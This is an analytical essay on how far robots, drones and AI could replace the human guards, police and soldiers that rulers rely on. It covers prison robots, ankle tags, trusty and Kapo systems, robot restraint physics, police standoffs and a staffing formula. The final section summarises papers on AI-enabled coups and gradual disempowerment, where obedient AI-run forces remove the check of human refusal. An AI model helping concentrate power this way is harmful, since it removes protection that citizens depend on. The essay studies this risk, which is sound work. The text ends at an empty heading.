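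According to an article in Military Police, the US Army's journal for that branch, a holding area for captives can be as simple as barbed wire and stakes, but planners also have to store food, water and fuel. A medium tent holds about 20 people, so fifty tents would hold about 1,000. At three litres of drinking water each, they would need three tonnes a day. Ground robots could haul the water, and the captives could unload and share it out.

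Wounded captives need much more hands-on work. Document Afterlives' *Soldier Training Manual ST 3-90.33* reproduces a brigade manual under which soldiers give them first aid and evacuate the serious cases through medical channels. Shooting wounded prisoners would take fewer hands, but it is a war crime.

### Robot guards and "smart prisons"

South Korea's justice ministry planned to spend $864,000 on robots for a month-long trial in a Pohang jail from March 2012, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korean robot prison guards* (2011). The robots were to patrol the corridors at night and scan the cells for injured prisoners or suspicious activity. Digital Trends reported that they were about five feet tall, steered by tags on the ceiling and supervised by a human guard. Yirka's *Robot guards being tested in South Korea* (2012) describes how a robot that found trouble alerted guards,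 who then dealt with it. These reports describe the plans and the design but give no results.

Fourteen years later, South Korea was still planning to automate the monitoring of prisoners, this time with data analysis. In The Korea Times' *Inside Korea's plan for AI-aided prisons* (2026), Lee Hong-yeon of the Korea Correctional Service describes software that would look for warning signs of violence, self-harm and escape, and leave decisions on treatment and parole to people. The justice ministry also wants more prison officers and a new danger allowance, according to Segye Ilbo's *범죄자가 교도관을 X로 알더라”…대통령 업무보고서 시민 호소 外*. South Korean prisons punished inmates 34,510 times in 2025, up 8.8% in a year. The request for more officers suggests that the robots did not solve the problem, though overcrowding has also made the job harder.

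Hong Kong began testing "smart prison" equipment in 2019, hoping to ease the load on staff, many of whom were quitting (South China Morning Post, *Robot warders check on inmates as Hong Kong tests ‘smart prison’ devices*). Wristbands would track prisoners' location and heart rate. The prisons also tested robotic arms that checked faeces for drugs (South China Morning Post, *Tracking wristbands, video monitoring systems and drug-detecting robots*). The arms would spare officers an unpleasant manual task, but they do not handle the prisoners themselves.

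Hong Kong's first smart prison, Tai Tam Gap, opened in May 2021. *Join Hands to Build Hong Kong's First Smart Prison*, an account by the government's engineering department (EMSD), claims that numerous trials were successful but gives no figures for escapes, assaults or staff. EMSD's *Intelligent Patrol Robot* requires the patrol robots, among other things, to pass through gaps 0.8 metres wide and run at no more than 45 decibels, since prisoners are asleep at night. On the Chinese mainland, Yancheng prison in Hebei province also automated observation, installing a system to follow every inmate by camera day and night, according to press reports in 2019.

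Singapore has gone furthest towards a machine that intervenes. Its prisons had already tried software that detects fights by their erratic movements, as part of a "prisons without guards" concept (South China Morning Post's *New tech system to detect prison fights, multi-use wrist tags for inmates*). In September 2026 the Singapore Prison Service (2026) presented PROTECT, a robot that patrols set routes by itself and streams video to a control centre. If prisoners ignore an order, an officer there can trigger a loud acoustic device, a distracting light or an irritant spray.

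The robot weighs 510 kilograms and its spray reaches five metres, according to The Straits Times' *Robots to be deployed to stop fights in Singapore prisons*. It would spray for about 20 seconds before officers arrived. At a demonstration, it drove through a plastic chair and sprayed water at two officers pretending to fight. The prison service said the robot could not yet detect incidents or act on them by itself.

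Singapore began a trial of three robots in three prisons in October. It lasts three months according to The Straits Times, and four according to Lianhe Zaobao (2026), which adds that the robots work only while prisoners are in the yard. Singapore recorded 76.7 assaults per 10,000 inmates in 2025, up from 54.4 the year before. If each prison held 1,000 people, which is a guess, there would be about 23 assaults a year across the three, or six to eight during the trial, and some of those would happen in cells. That is probably too few to show whether the robots reduce violence, though the trial may show whether they get stuck or annoy the staff.

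If the robot works, it replaces the first officers to rush in, but someone still has to pull apart two men who keep fighting through the spray and take them to a nurse.

Russia's prison service began testing two patrol robots at two institutions in the Samara region in 2026. The robots record breaches of prison rules and transmit the data, either autonomously or under an operator's control, according to the Russian technology site CNews (2026). The service told Lenta.ru (2026) that one aim was to reduce staff workload. The service says the tests produced objective data, but CNews reports none of it.

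For cell searches, Singapore hopes to have humanoid robots by 2028, as the headline of CNA's *Blast investigations, prison cell searches* (2026) indicates.

### Walking a prisoner somewhere else

A drone can escort a prisoner who can walk, has nowhere to hide, and believes that its operator will shoot him if he runs. The Russian soldiers who followed drones to Ukrainian lines met these conditions, at least for most of the way. They also wanted to get there, while a convict being taken to a labour camp has every reason to look for somewhere to hide.

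A drone's threat weakens the longer a prisoner has to walk. If a small drone can fly for 25 minutes and the prisoner walks at four kilometres an hour, he covers about 1.7 kilometres per battery, so a ten-kilometre march would take two and a half hours and six drones in turn. At any handover, or in any wood or village on the way, he may decide he can disappear before the next shot.

If a prisoner sits down by the road, shooting him may keep the rest of the column walking. It also shows the others what happens to anyone too weak to go on, so those who are tiring have less to lose by running. A prisoner with a broken leg can't obey an order to walk. Ukraine uses ground robots to carry its own wounded, but somebody has to lift a casualty who can't climb on.

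A locked van can hold a prisoner during the journey, and a remote operator could lock the doors, but the prisoner still has to get in and out. A state can avoid some journeys by holding court hearings by video. Singapore has raised the number of video court rooms and cubicles for prisoners from 17 to 81, according to Home Team News' *All in a day's work*. The Singapore Prison Service (2026) has used the new facility since March 2026. Each video hearing removes an escort without any robot. Video also works for some medical appointments, though not for an X-ray or an operation.

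### Prisoners as guards

Regimes found long ago that prisoners could do most of the custody work that needs human hands. In several southern American states, officials gave selected convicts, called trusties, authority over the others, and in Arkansas and Mississippi they gave some of them guns. The US Supreme Court reported in *Hutto v. Finney* (1978) that the Cummins prison farm in Arkansas held about 1,000 men at the end of the 1960s and employed only eight guards who were not convicts, with only two of them on duty at night.

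The trusty system worked because officials could reward trusties and take the rewards away. Trusties got better food, better quarters and power over other prisoners, and in Mississippi a trusty who shot an escaping prisoner could hope for early release. They also sold favours and abused the men under them, and in the 1970s federal courts ordered both states to end the system.

Texas prisons used inmates known as building tenders to keep order in the cell blocks. After a court case forced the state to give them up in the early 1980s, it had to hire thousands of officers to do their work. Gangs gained power, and prisoners killed about 50 other prisoners in 1984 and 1985. Crowding was one cause, but officials had also lost their informers and enforcers in the cells before the new officers had learned the job.

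The Nazi concentration camps used the method on the largest scale. The SS, which ran the camps, appointed prisoners to run the barracks, lead work details, keep records and hand out food. The work-detail leaders, called Kapos, often beat other prisoners to meet the SS's demands. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, told German generals in 1944 that Kapos kept driving the other prisoners because a Kapo who failed to satisfy the SS would lose his post and have to sleep among them again, and they would kill him on the first night.

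SS figures for January 1945 list about 714,000 concentration camp prisoners and 41,000 guards, about 17 prisoners per guard. The guards manned the towers and the perimeter, and chose and punished the prisoner functionaries. The system therefore still needed tens of thousands of willing enforcers, though far fewer than it would have without the functionaries' work.

The SS forced prisoners to do even the worst of the physical work. At Auschwitz, members of the Sonderkommando, most of them Jewish, had to carry bodies out of the gas chambers and burn them, knowing that the SS would probably kill them as well. Fear of death made them work as long as obeying seemed to postpone it. On 7 October 1944, when they expected to be killed next, some of them rose up, set fire to a crematorium and killed three SS men. The SS killed about 450 members of the Sonderkommando.

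This history is the best evidence that a ruler wouldn't need robots with hands to run a prison. He could watch the prisoner guards with cameras, mount remotely operated guns on the towers, and reward the prisoners who obeyed. Eight people at screens might have done the work of the eight outside guards at Cummins.

But the outsiders in these systems could walk in and remove a trusty who had changed sides, or protect one whom the others wanted to kill. If nobody could enter, the prisoner guards would soon control the food and the keys, and officials would have to bargain with them, starve the whole block or shoot into it. When prisoners seized part of Attica prison in New York in 1971, the state dropped gas from a helicopter, then police and prison officers went in shooting and killed 29 prisoners and ten hostages. Gas and guns could end the resistance, but officers had to enter to retake the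 prison.

### Ankle tags and house arrest

Electronic monitoring avoids most of the work of running a prison by leaving the person at home. An officer fastens a tag to his ankle, and he then feeds himself, goes to his own doctor and charges the tag's battery. The tag transmits his location, so the state can track him with almost no labor, and he restricts his own movements because he expects harsher treatment if he doesn't.

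These invented numbers illustrate the possible savings in officer time. A prison block for 100 people with two posts filled at all hours uses 17,520 officer hours a year. Suppose officials instead tag those 100 people and let them go home, and ten breach the rules each year. If each breach takes four officers five hours to resolve, the breaches take 200 officer hours a year, plus the time of whoever watches the alerts.

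When a tag wearer leaves his permitted area, cuts the strap or lets the battery die, the monitoring centre gets an alert. Staff usually phone him first. The tag can't hold him, so if he doesn't answer or go back, officers have to find him, and a court can send him to prison.

In Seoul in August 2021, for example, Kang Yoon-sung, a convicted sex offender, killed a woman at his home and then cut off his tag. Officers went to the house but did not go in, reportedly because they had no warrant. He killed a second woman before he gave himself up, less than two days after cutting the tag.

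South Korea is trying to get warnings earlier and send people faster. From 2027 the justice ministry will pilot an AI system that analyses sex offenders' locations, criminal records and interview notes and alerts staff to a risk of reoffending, according to Seoul Shinmun's *법무부, ‘AI 재범예측’ 시스템 내년 시범 운영…보호관찰관 ‘임시조치’ 신설 추진도* (2026). The ministry also plans to have teams manage tagged offenders. Segye Ilbo reports that the ministry is developing a way to share offenders' live locations with police so that officers can reach the scene quickly. These measures would speed up the response without reducing the number of officers who must go in person.

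Tagging also depends on choosing people who will mostly comply, which means people with a home and something to lose. A ruler's opponents may have both, but at home they are among friends, so house arrest has to keep visitors out as well as the prisoner in. Myanmar's military rulers held the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi at her lakeside house in Yangon for about 15 of the 21 years to 2010, with guards at the gate. In May 2009 an American admirer, John Yettaw, swam across the lake and stayed two nights. An ankle tag on her would not have detected him, because it would have shown only that she was at home.

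## What robot hands can do to a person so far

Robots already grip and carry objects in factories and warehouses. To replace enforcers' hands, they would also have to take hold of people against their will, and people are much harder to handle than objects.

### Why a person is harder to hold than a box

A person who resists is harder for a robot to hold than a box, which keeps its shape and stays where the robot last saw it. The person twists and pulls, and their skin slides over the muscle beneath, so a grip that seems firm can slip. Squeezing too hard can break a wrist. The robot has to measure how hard it is pressing and adjust many times a second, while staying upright.

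The engineering specification ISO/TS 15066 (2016) lists force and pressure limits for robots that work beside people. The limits cover 29 areas of the body and are based largely on when pressure starts to hurt. The table compares some of them with the forces in a struggle.

| Force | Newtons | Roughly the weight of |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for pressing on the face | 65 | 7 kg |
| Limit for a hand or finger | 140 | 14 kg |
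| Limit for a forearm or wrist | 160 | 16 kg |
| Limit for the back or shoulders | 210 | 21 kg |
| Pull that tips a 40 kg robot unless it steps | about 40 | 4 kg |
| Pull that makes the robot's feet slide | about 235 | 24 kg |
| Hardest a 75 kg man can pull before his shoes slip | about 440 | 45 kg |

The last three rows are rough calculations. They assume that the man pulls horizontally, a metre above the floor, on a robot whose feet reach ten centimetres from its centre. They also assume that his shoes and the robot's feet grip the floor equally well (a friction coefficient of 0.6). The robot weighs the same as a humanoid that patrols with police in the Bantian area of Shenzhen, in southern China. NDTV Profit reports that the humanoid weighs about 40 kilograms and is 1.38 metres tall.

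A robot can keep its balance when pulled by leaning back or taking a step, as people do, but a light one still loses a tug-of-war because its feet slide. Singapore's 510-kilogram prison robot would be very hard to drag, but a machine that heavy is hard to get up a staircase or into a crowded bedroom.

Force limits alone would not make a robot safe, because how long the pressure lasts also matters. Police officers have killed people, including George Floyd, by holding them face down and pressing on their necks and backs for minutes. A robot holding someone down would have to notice when he stopped struggling because he couldn't breathe.

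Handcuffs avoid some of these problems because the ring is narrower than the hand, so it can hold without squeezing the wrist. But somebody has to put the ring around the wrist, and people who resist arrest often fight hardest at that moment.

### Robots built to give way

Most research on physical contact between people and robots assumes that the robot should give way. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) treats a push as a correction, which means that the robot's planned movement and the objective behind it are wrong. The robot should then work out from the push what the person wants. That makes sense for a robot carrying cups in a kitchen, but a guard has to restrain a prisoner who wrenches his arm away, even though it is clear what the prisoner wants.

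The controller in *Compliance while resisting* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes a little closer to holding on. It imitates a shear-thickening fluid, such as cornstarch in water, which flows when stirred slowly and stiffens when hit. A robot arm with this controller moves easily when a person guides it but resists sudden impacts. Chen and colleagues compared the controller with two others on fixed and mobile arms and tried it in a factory.

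A prisoner could defeat such a robot by pulling slowly. A guard needs a grip that resists a steady pull but gives a little when the prisoner throws himself sideways. Stopping a 75-kilogram man moving at one metre per second takes an average force of 750 newtons if it happens in a tenth of a second, but only 150 if it takes half a second. He moves about 25 centimetres during the slower stop, compared with five during the faster one, so a gentle grip needs room to move with him.

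Muramatsu, Itaguchi and Katsura (2022), in *Involuntary Stabilization in Discrete-Event Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, warn that a person and a robot can also drive each other's force up in a feedback loop until it endangers the person. They studied the errors people make when they try to reproduce a force with a finger, wrist or foot. These errors moved the force closer to an equilibrium level when it was far from that level and away from it when it was near, so the force neither grew without limit nor settled down.

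Someone trying to escape has no reason to stop pushing harder. Suppose he answers each push with 20% more force and the robot does the same. If they start at 20 newtons, the force reaches nearly 180 after each has raised it six times, which is above the limit for a wrist. If the robot stopped raising its force, he would get free.

There seems to be no published experiment in which a robot restrained a person who was really trying to get away. Volunteers would have to fight a machine strong enough to injure them, and few ethics committees would approve that. An army or police force could run such tests in secret, so some states may have tried more than has been published.

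### Lifting people, and working outside the laboratory

Lifting a patient is the nearest peaceful equivalent to carrying away a limp protester. In 2015 the Japanese research institute RIKEN presented Robear, a 140-kilogram prototype for moving patients from a bed to a wheelchair. It spread its legs to steady itself while lifting and pulled them in to fit through doorways. Hospitals more often use hoists, in which a motor takes the weight, but staff first have to roll the patient over, without trapping an arm, to get a sling underneath.

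Police could in principle lift a limp protester with a hoist today, although someone would have to get him onto the sling, and he might link arms with his neighbour. Among people who refuse to cooperate, limp protesters will probably be the first that robots can handle, because they aren't fighting.

Humanoid robots have quickly become better at moving. *From dance floor to war*, a Reuters investigation in The Indian Express, reports that some ran 100 metres faster than Usain Bolt at a competition in China in August 2026. But no one pulls at a robot while it runs on a track. The article also describes humanoids as energy-intensive and unreliable outside controlled demonstrations. Epoch AI similarly found that most robotic work that involves handling objects remains in the lab.

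Even a good success rate on single tasks may not be enough, because an arrest combines many of them. If an arrest has *n* steps, each succeeds with probability *p*, and any failure ruins the whole, then the chance of completing it is *pⁿ*. For ten steps:

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all ten | Failed arrests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | about 400 |
| 99% | 90% | about 100 |
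| 99.9% | 99% | about 10 |

A robot folding laundry can pick up a dropped shirt and try again, so its real success rate can be much higher than this formula predicts. But it may not get another chance if it fails to close the second handcuff, because the man it is arresting now has one hand free and a steel cuff hanging from the other.

### Police standoffs in Sacramento, Austin and Lubbock

The police case that drew the most attention in 2026 involved a drone. On 18 June, deputies in Sacramento County, California, surrounded a house where a wanted parolee was hiding. CBS News' *Sacramento County deputies use drone to disarm suspect in standoff* says someone had reportedly seen him with a firearm earlier and he did not answer negotiators. A drone found him in a corner of the garage. According to Police1, he was lying on the floor with a knife in one hand and the other hand hidden. Deputies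 thought he was either playing dead or lying in wait.

Police taped a strong magnet to a drone and flew it within inches of a standoff suspect, where the magnet pulled a knife out of his hand, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Drone Uses Magnet to Disarm Standoff Suspect* (2026). The drone was a $999 hobbyist model, DroneXL (2026) reports. The team established only after the knife was gone that the man had an altered level of consciousness and was not setting an ambush. A robot dog then cleared debris, and a live police dog seized him.

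The sheriff's office called the operation, in which officers disarmed a suspect inside a home with a magnet attached to a drone, a nationwide first. It can only be a first for drones, since a ground robot took a weapon from a barricaded man in Los Angeles County in 2016. The suspect was apparently unconscious and showed no visible resistance (Bindman, *Calif. officers attach magnet to drone, disarm suspect inside home*). The security expert Bruce Schneier called it "one small step towards robot police officers" (*Robot Police Officers*, 2026), but a reader commented below his piece that the method would have failed if the man had even tensed his hand.

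A drone of this type weighs less than 400 grams, so even if it pulled with twice its own weight, it would exert under eight newtons. An adult can squeeze with several hundred. People who are awake can also fight back against the drone. In another standoff in the same county, a man who refused to leave his home shot a drone down before deputies detained him, according to CBS News' *Suspect barricaded in Sacramento County home detained after shooting down drone*.

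In July 2020, a police bomb-disposal robot in Austin, Texas, used its arm on a car rather than a person, breaking one of the windows. A state trooper had begun following the driver, Lauren Mestas, aged 24, because of the anti-police slogans on her car windows, according to The Intercept's *Texas Deployed SWAT, Bomb Robot, Small Army of Cops* (2020). The police computer listed the car as stolen because Mestas had reported it missing and then found it. She panicked and stopped in the middle of a bridge, where police boxed her in with two armoured vehicles and used the robot.

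Officers then told her to open the door, step out, lie face down and crawl backwards towards them. She did this herself, and officers tied her wrists. The state police said she had ignored orders to get out, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Woman taken into custody, questioned and released following SWAT standoff*. Mestas told The Intercept that she never heard them over her music and had kept her hands up because she was afraid of being shot. Police questioned her and released her without charges.

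Wyllie (2020), in *How Robots are an Effective Tool for Law Enforcement*, cites what is probably the same case as an example of a robot helping with an arrest, although he places it on an interstate highway in late September. The robot removed one barrier between Mestas and the officers, but it isn't clear that this was necessary, since she said she would have got out if she had understood what they wanted. In Houston, according to Carscoops, operators used a robot with a battering-ram arm to break a truck's window and then make a larger hole in its side, after police had apparently tried tear gas on a driver who wouldn't come out.

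A bomb-squad robot in Lubbock, Texas, came closer than any other machine to overpowering a person. According to The Nightly's *Police robot outsmarts suspect and runs him over during standoff in Texas*, a man had locked himself in a hotel room and allegedly fired a shot, and an officer had shot him. When the robot reached for him through the window, he threw a sheet over it. The operator shook the sheet off and released tear gas into the room, and the man climbed out and dropped to the ground. The operator then drove the robot over him.

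| Case | What the machine did | The person's condition | Who took hold of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacramento County, 2026 | Pulled a knife from his hand | Barely conscious | A police dog, then deputies |
| Austin, 2020 | Broke a car window | Frightened, hands up by her account | Officers |
| Lubbock, undated | Reached for him, gassed him and drove over him | Wounded and resisting | A SWAT team |

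People steered all these machines, and people or a live dog made every seizure. The Lubbock robot did affect a man who was resisting, but mostly with gas and its own weight. Its arm had reached for him but ran into a bedsheet. Police could hardly drive a robot over a demonstrator for refusing to stand up.

### Cords, poles and dogs

Some devices restrain people without anything like a hand. The BolaWrap, from the American company Wrap Technologies, fires a cord about two and a half metres long that winds around a person's legs or arms. Small hooks on the cord catch in clothing. An officer can use it from several metres away. A person whose legs are wrapped can't run, and may fall hard if he was already running.

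The success rate of such a device depends on what counts as success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers fire ten cords. Seven wrap properly, five stop the person, and in three cases the officers need no further force to make the arrest. The company could advertise a 70% success rate, while a sceptical police chief could report 30%. Even 30% overstates how well the device replaces hands, because officers still walked up and cuffed the person in all three cases.

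Entangling a man who is running away mostly leaves him unable to walk, so police have to carry him or take the cord off, and he may start fighting again when they do. A cord adds almost nothing against people who are sitting down. A net has the same drawbacks and takes longer to remove. Japanese police also use long poles with a U-shaped end to pin a man against a wall. This keeps officers out of reach of a knife, but whoever holds the pole needs strong arms.

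The oldest substitute for an officer's hands is a dog. A trained police dog can chase a man up a staircase, grip him with its jaws and let go on command. It usually weighs less than the humanoid in Bantian, but it can do this partly because it has a low body and four legs. But like a wristlock, its bite works by hurting people.

Much of the difficulty of building robot hands comes from the need to avoid injuring people. A ruler who didn't mind broken wrists could manage with much cruder machines than a hospital or a British police force, but those machines would still have to catch people and keep hold of them.

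### Forecasts for police humanoids

Forecasts of robot police officers differ largely because they cover different work.

| Source | What the robots would do | When | Would they seize people who resist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivan Sun, criminologist | Full patrols in China | Three to five years from 2026 | He expects them to use force |
| Singapore's government | Search cells, check yards, handle dangerous materials | By 2028 | Not among the stated uses |
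| Chinese military researchers | Clear buildings alongside soldiers | Five to ten years from 2025 | Not specified |
| Ravinder Singh, police lieutenant | Take reports, direct traffic, translate | Within a decade | No |

Sun, a professor at the University of Delaware, made his forecast at a scientific conference in Phoenix. Elliott's *'Robocops' could patrol Britain's streets within three years, police experts say* quotes him as saying that a robot could chase a robber for five miles without tiring and tell from 100 metres away whether he had a weapon. This is following and observation, which machines are already good at. Sun also expects robots to use force, but the article gives no evidence of a robot that could take hold of the robber after the chase.

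The headline also goes further than Sun's own forecast of three to five years for China, with Britain following soon afterwards. He and colleagues at Northumbria University plan to ask 500 to 1,000 British officers how acceptable they find a service robot and a crime-fighting robot, but the officers will see the robots only in animated films, where their hands always work.

His forecast could come true even if robot hands don't improve. Hangzhou's traffic robots can't stop anyone, but police could send similar machines on full patrols if human officers waited nearby. Authorities cited by NDTV Profit say the robots now patrolling in China are meant to assist officers rather than replace them.

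In September 2026 Singapore's government opened a centre for public-safety humanoids, with funding of about 100 million Singapore dollars, according to The Straits Times' *AI humanoid robots to be deployed with Home Team officers by 2028*. Engineers can test the robots there in a mock prison cell and at a mock bomb site. Edwin Tong, the minister who opened the centre, said the robots would do routine or dangerous work, while officers would do the work that calls for empathy, judgement and leadership.

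Searching cells is a sensible first task for robots because the cells in a prison tend to look alike. Guards can also take the prisoner out beforehand, so the robot handles mattresses and clothes rather than a person. If it missed some hidden objects, a guard could still check the cells that mattered most.

Chinese military interest in humanoids is serious but at an early stage. Reuters reviewed more than 100 procurement notices, studies, patents and other documents, and found no evidence that any Chinese army unit had deployed an armed humanoid. The Indian Express describes a 2025 study by researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, in which six robots, humanoid or otherwise, join two assault teams and clear a building room by room. It doesn't specify how they should treat any civilians they meet. According to UNN's *China is preparing humanoid robots for combat operations*,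 an article in the army's newspaper suggested that humanoids could move from supporting troops to fighting, and use weapons after a human had confirmed the target.

A robot that could do all this might still be unable to arrest anyone. It needs legs, balance and a weapon to clear an enemy building, but it can shoot the soldiers inside instead of holding them. For simpler work, such as scouting or carrying supplies, Juo-Min Chou of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research thinks that four-legged, tracked or wheeled robots would usually be cheaper.

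The Chinese military seems to want better robot hands too. A September 2025 tender linked to the university was for a perception and precise manipulation system for a humanoid, according to RMF24's *Chiny tworzą armię humanoidalnych robotów. Bezpośredni udział na polu walki*. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had won the contract. The state arms company Norinco has also shown a humanoid called Fuxi, which it says can do sentry duty and patrols. An operator can steer it by remote control.

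### Doubts about hands and doubts about judgement

Critics of police robots worry that a robot can't physically do the work, or that it shouldn't decide whom to arrest or how much force to use. These worries call for different solutions. Singh's objections in *Humanoids in uniform* are mostly of the second kind, and would apply even to a robot with perfect hands. He writes that humanoids lack the emotional intelligence, cultural awareness and discretion that many police situations require, and that mistakes such as misidentifying a suspect could quickly destroy public trust.

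Deputies in Sacramento had to judge whether a motionless man was dangerous or ill, and they had to get a knife out of his hand. A drone could take the knife only because he didn't resist. A better robot could have taken it even if he had gripped it, without being any better at judging why he was lying there.

Remote operation lets a robot use a person's judgement, but the delay makes physical handling harder. Suppose video takes a fifth of a second to reach the operator and his command takes another fifth to return. Even if he reacts instantly, a prisoner pulling away at one metre per second moves 40 centimetres before the robot responds. The robot therefore has to control its own grip, while the operator decides whether it should hold on.

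Judgement matters less to a ruler who doesn't care whether he arrests the right people. He could tolerate robot mistakes that would ruin a police chief who answers to courts and voters, though not if the robots seized his own officials or let his enemies go. But he still needs robots that can keep hold of prisoners, unless he is content for the robots to kill them.

Software could well improve faster at judgement than at holding people, because there is far more material to train it on judgement, including written reports, court decisions and recorded calls. Very few recordings capture what a person's hands feel while restraining someone who is struggling. Officers could wear sensor gloves while practising arrests on each other, which would help a robot learn how to bring a wrist to a cuff. But a colleague pretending to resist stops when someone gets hurt, and doesn't fight like a man who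 expects ten years in prison.

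## How many people a force equipped with machines would still need

Until robots can restrain someone who is struggling, a ruler has to employ people who can, and those people may refuse orders. Two papers from 2025 argue that the need for willing staff has always limited rulers, and that AI could remove this limit.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power across society. They call people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders a crucial check on power throughout history. Robots that fully replaced soldiers and obeyed one person would remove that check. They add that a plotter wouldn't need to automate a whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

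*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower loss of the same check. A government can't do too much harm to the part of the population its soldiers and police come from, because those soldiers and police could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. They can also refuse particular orders, individually or as whole units. States also depend on their citizens for labour and taxes, and tax collection relies on most people paying without being forced. The paper notes that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces.

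Neither paper breaks enforcement down into tasks. Kulveit and colleagues mention surveillance and autonomous military units. Forethought's paper assumes AI that can control robots able to fully replace soldiers and manual labourers, so the question of which tasks need human hands does not arise. In episode 46 of the AXRP podcast, Davidson calls the idea of robots replacing soldiers one for one "just a simplification" and expects hundreds of AI systems to run different kinds of equipment.

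In one scenario, whether a president needs people depends on the task. He orders drones to clear a protest, and they probably don't shoot everyone but make people go home. Drones might already be able to do that. But to jail someone who later refuses to go along with him, he needs somebody to make the arrest.

### A staffing formula

If machines can do only some of the work, the ruler still needs staff, and a simple formula gives a rough idea of how many:

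*n* = *h* × *s* + (1 − *h*)/*k* + *m*

Here *n* is the staff the force would need with machines, as a share of its staff today, and *h* is the share of today's work that is handling. To cope with peaks, the force keeps *s* times as many handlers as an average day requires. Each remote operator does the non-handling work of *k* of today's staff, and *m* is the number of people who maintain the machines, as a share of today's staff.

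Surveys of police contacts suggest that *h* is a few per cent in ordinary policing, though they count contacts, not hours. If *h* is 5%, *s* is 3, *k* is 10 and *m* is 5%, all invented values, the force would need about 30% of its present staff. The table shows how that share changes with other values.

| Assumptions | Handlers | Operators | Upkeep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 15% | 9.5% | 5% | about 30% |
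| Each operator replaces 50 people | 15% | 1.9% | 5% | about 22% |
| Machines need no operators at all | 15% | 0% | 5% | 20% |
| *k* is 50, and peaks take ten times the usual handlers | 50% | 1.9% | 5% | about 57% |
| *k* is 50, and handling is 1% of the work | 3% | 2% | 5% | about 10% |
| *k* is 50, and handling is 10% of the work | 30% | 1.8% | 5% | about 37% |

Better software soon stops reducing staff by much, because once each operator replaces 50 people, removing the operators altogether cuts staffing by only another two percentage points. Most of the remaining staff are handlers, and most handlers are held in reserve for emergencies.

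Handlers are also harder to share between places than operators. An operator can switch from a quiet town to a riot 500 kilometres away in seconds, but a team that carries people has to travel there. If protests break out in one city at a time, a national squad can move between them and *s* can stay low. If 20 cities protest on the same day, each needs its own team.

The formula treats *h* as fixed, but *h* would probably rise if people learned that few handlers were available. A ruler can lower it by making prisoners or captives do the handling, as guards did at the Cummins prison farm.

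Of the four inputs, *k* has the widest range. Each soldier in the Israeli control room at Nahal Oz watched 15 camera views, which suggests a high *k* for observation. For large armed drones, *k* seems low. The US Air Force said in 2011 that it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours, counting mechanics and the analysts who watched its video. Small drones need far fewer people, but a Ukrainian attack drone commonly has a crew of two or more, who fly one drone at a time. Police forces seldom publish comparable figures for their drones and robots.

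### How many enforcers per thousand people

The formula gives a share, so the number of people still needed also depends on how many enforcers a country starts with. *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (Quinlivan, 1995) collects figures for police forces, occupations and campaigns against insurgents. The last two columns of the table apply its ratios to an imaginary country of ten million people.

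| Case | Enforcers per 1,000 people | For ten million people | If machines cut staff to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| American zone of Germany after October 1945 | 2.2 | 22,000 | about 6,500 |
| UN force in Cambodia, early 1990s | 2.2 | 22,000 | about 6,500 |
| United States, sworn police officers | 2.3 | 23,000 | about 6,800 |
| Punjab, India, during the Sikh insurgency | 5.7 | 57,000 | about 17,000 |
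| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 66,000 | about 19,500 |
| Malaya, 1952, and Northern Ireland | about 20 | 200,000 | about 59,000 |

The American figure rises to 3.1 if it includes the police's civilian staff, and most police forces have changed size since 1995.

The same ratio of enforcers to population had very different results in Germany and Cambodia. Quinlivan writes that the US Constabulary, with one constable for every 450 Germans, was entirely adequate for keeping public order and controlling the black market. The UN force in Cambodia had no presence outside the large towns and could not plausibly coerce the armed factions. The Germans had surrendered and the Cambodian factions had not, so the ratio probably matters less than how many people are already willing to obey.

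Quinlivan argues that the size of the force needed depends on the population, because most of the work is protecting and controlling ordinary people. He quotes Richard Clutterbuck, who, writing about the war in Malaya in 1966, called it "a dangerous illusion" to count how many soldiers it takes to tie down each guerrilla. Much of this work is patrolling, watching and running checkpoints, which machines do comparatively well. An occupying army might therefore be able to replace a larger share of its people with machines than a police force could, at least while residents mostly obey.

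Quinlivan's figures later became the rule that success takes 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants, which Small Wars Journal credits to him. The US Army and Marine Corps put the figure into their doctrine in 2006 and had dropped it by 2013 or 2014. Quinlivan called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and said that the forces in them did not always win. McGrath argues in *Troop Density* that the standard rests on questionable assumptions.

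Statistical studies disagree on whether more troops help. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency III* (2016) compares seven of them. Three found no meaningful relationship between troop density and the outcome of an insurgency, while others found one. The Institute for Defense Analyses found a link in 41 conflicts. Commanders send more troops to wars that are going badly, which could hide a real effect. The ratios still show how large a force rulers and occupiers have thought they needed.

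If the few battalions Forethought describes were three, they might have 2,000 soldiers, or 0.2 for every 1,000 people in a country of ten million. That is less than a tenth of the ratio in Cambodia. In the AXRP interview, Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how so few can win a coup. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so they side with whoever they expect to win. The plotters seize a radio station and announce that the army supports them, which looks true if nobody contradicts them.

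A coup by 2,000 soldiers succeeds because the rest of the army and police then go back to work for the new ruler. That many soldiers can take over an existing force but not replace one. A ruler who seized power with a few thousand drones would still need the police afterwards, unless the drones could also do police work.

Quinlivan's calculations on troop rotation show why a long crisis takes so many people. If an army keeps a third of its soldiers deployed on six-month tours, each soldier gets 12 months at home between tours, and if it keeps a fifth deployed, each gets 24. He calculated that holding a city of one million at ten soldiers per 1,000 people could take about a quarter of the US Army's regular infantry battalions. A ruler can call in every handler for a weekend, but to keep three times the usual number on duty for a year, with a third of his handlers deployed at a time, he needs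 a total of nine times the usual number. *n* then rises from about 22% to 52%, even if each operator replaces 50 people.

### Whether the remaining staff could restrain a ruler

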